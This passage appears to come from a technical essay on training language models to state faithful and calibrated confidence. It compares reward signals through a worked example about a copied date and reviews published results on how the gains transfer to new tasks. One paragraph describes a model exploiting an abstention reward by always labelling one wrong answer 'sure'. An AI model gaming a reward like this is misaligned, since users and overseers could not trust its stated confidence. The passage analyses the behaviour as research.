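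The confidence that training for correctness teaches depends on whether the model can distinguish this question from others with the same level of agreement. Suppose there are 100 such questions, and the model's usual answer is right on 84. Twenty of them concern towns whose web pages all copy one another, and the model gets only eight of those right, compared with 76 of the other 80. A model that can't detect copied pages minimises its average squared error by stating 84% every time, which gives an error of 0.134. If its activations track copied pages, it can state 40% for those towns and 95% for the rest, which reduces the error to 0.086. The table shows the confidence in 1913 that each signal would favour.

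| Training signal | If the model can't detect copied pages | If it can |
|---|---|---|
| Agreement among samples | 0.95 | 0.95 |
| Liu and colleagues' mixed reward | 0.94 | 0.91 |
| Spread of samples, converted to a chance of error | 0.84 | 0.84 |
| Squared error against the answer key | 0.84 | 0.40 |

Jenane and colleagues' method uses marked answers, but it would give the same target to all questions with the same spread, so it would correct the model's general overconfidence without teaching it to doubt the copied date. Only the squared-error reward makes full use of the cue, and only if the answer key has the right date. Even then, the model has to try a low figure occasionally, and the confidence prior makes that less likely.

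*Teaching LLMs to Abstain via Fine-Grained Semantic Confidence Reward* addresses consistent errors differently. The model answers "sure" or "unsure", and the reward favours "sure" when at least half of ten samples share the answer's meaning. A model could exploit this by settling on one wrong answer and always calling it "sure", so the method adds a reward for right answers. That extra reward is the same whether the model says "sure" or "unsure", so it can't teach doubt about the wrong date, 1913, and can only encourage the model to switch to the right one, 1931. At the start of training, a batch of ten samples would include 1931 about 40% of the time, so the method would have some right answers to reinforce. If the model never produced the right date, the extra reward would have no effect, and "sure" would still earn more reward than "unsure".

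### When faithfulness and calibration improve together

Most questions aren't this extreme, and training can often improve both measures. Suppose a model says it is 95% sure of the river bridge's date, when its samples agree 60% of the time and its record is 45%. Lowering the stated figure to 60% makes it both more faithful and better calibrated. The conflict starts below 60%, where each further step towards the record moves the figure away from the samples. For any stated confidence $c$,

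$$|c-g|+|c-p|\ge|g-p|,$$

so the two gaps can't add up to less than 0.15 here. Only a change in the model itself, such that its agreement matches its accuracy, would remove the conflict.

In Jenane and colleagues' results on ordinary trivia questions, training on either target brought much of the benefit of training on the other. The rank correlation between stated doubt and the spread of the samples was 0.17 when the untrained model reasoned before stating its doubt. Training on squared error raised it to 0.52, even though that reward never used the spread. Training on the converted spread raised it to 0.67 and was nearly as good as training on squared error at ranking right answers above wrong ones.

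*Retrieval-Augmented Linguistic Calibration* (2026) also reports gains in both faithfulness and calibration. It fits several confidence signals to a record of right and wrong answers, then adjusts the wording. The best signal, based on the meanings of sampled answers, improved both measures on all three benchmarks.

Liu and colleagues report that their method preserves calibration, but their results don't establish this for the confidence users see. Their squared error compares accuracy with agreement among the model's samples, rather than with its stated confidence. It therefore measures how well stated confidence would predict accuracy if it matched that agreement perfectly. For Llama after training, the error was 0.26. Stating its average accuracy, 41%, for every answer would have done slightly better, with an error of at most 0.24. For Qwen, agreement predicted accuracy better than a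 constant would have, with an error of 0.19 against about 0.245.

### Whether the gains carry over to new tasks

Liu and colleagues trained only on PopQA, yet both 8-billion-parameter models scored above 0.8 on all ten datasets, including mathematics and science questions. Not every method with the same target generalized this well. After ordinary reinforcement learning for faithfulness, Qwen scored 0.75 on PopQA but only 0.20 on a test of spotting hallucinations. FUT kept its gains on two other sets of trivia questions. In Liu and colleagues' wider comparison, the FUT version of Llama scored between 0.63 and 0.70 on every dataset.

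Calibration transferred less well to new tasks. Damani and colleagues' error of 0.03 rose to 0.21 on six other datasets, though this was still better than the untrained model's 0.40 and the 0.46 after ordinary reinforcement learning. On new tasks, the confidence figures the model gave for contradictory answers also often added up to more than 100%. Wang and colleagues' extra round of training helped, but the error was still 18% on general questions, compared with 9% on mathematics.

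One reason for the difference may be that a faithful model can use the same rule on every task, such as saying 60% when 60% of its samples agree. A calibrated model needs to know how often answers with 60% agreement are right, which varies from task to task. However, after training on trivia, Jenane and colleagues' model had a calibration error of only 3% on school mathematics. Its average confidence was about right, but it gave a right answer higher confidence than a wrong one just 67% of the time, so its confidence was a weak guide to which answers needed checking.
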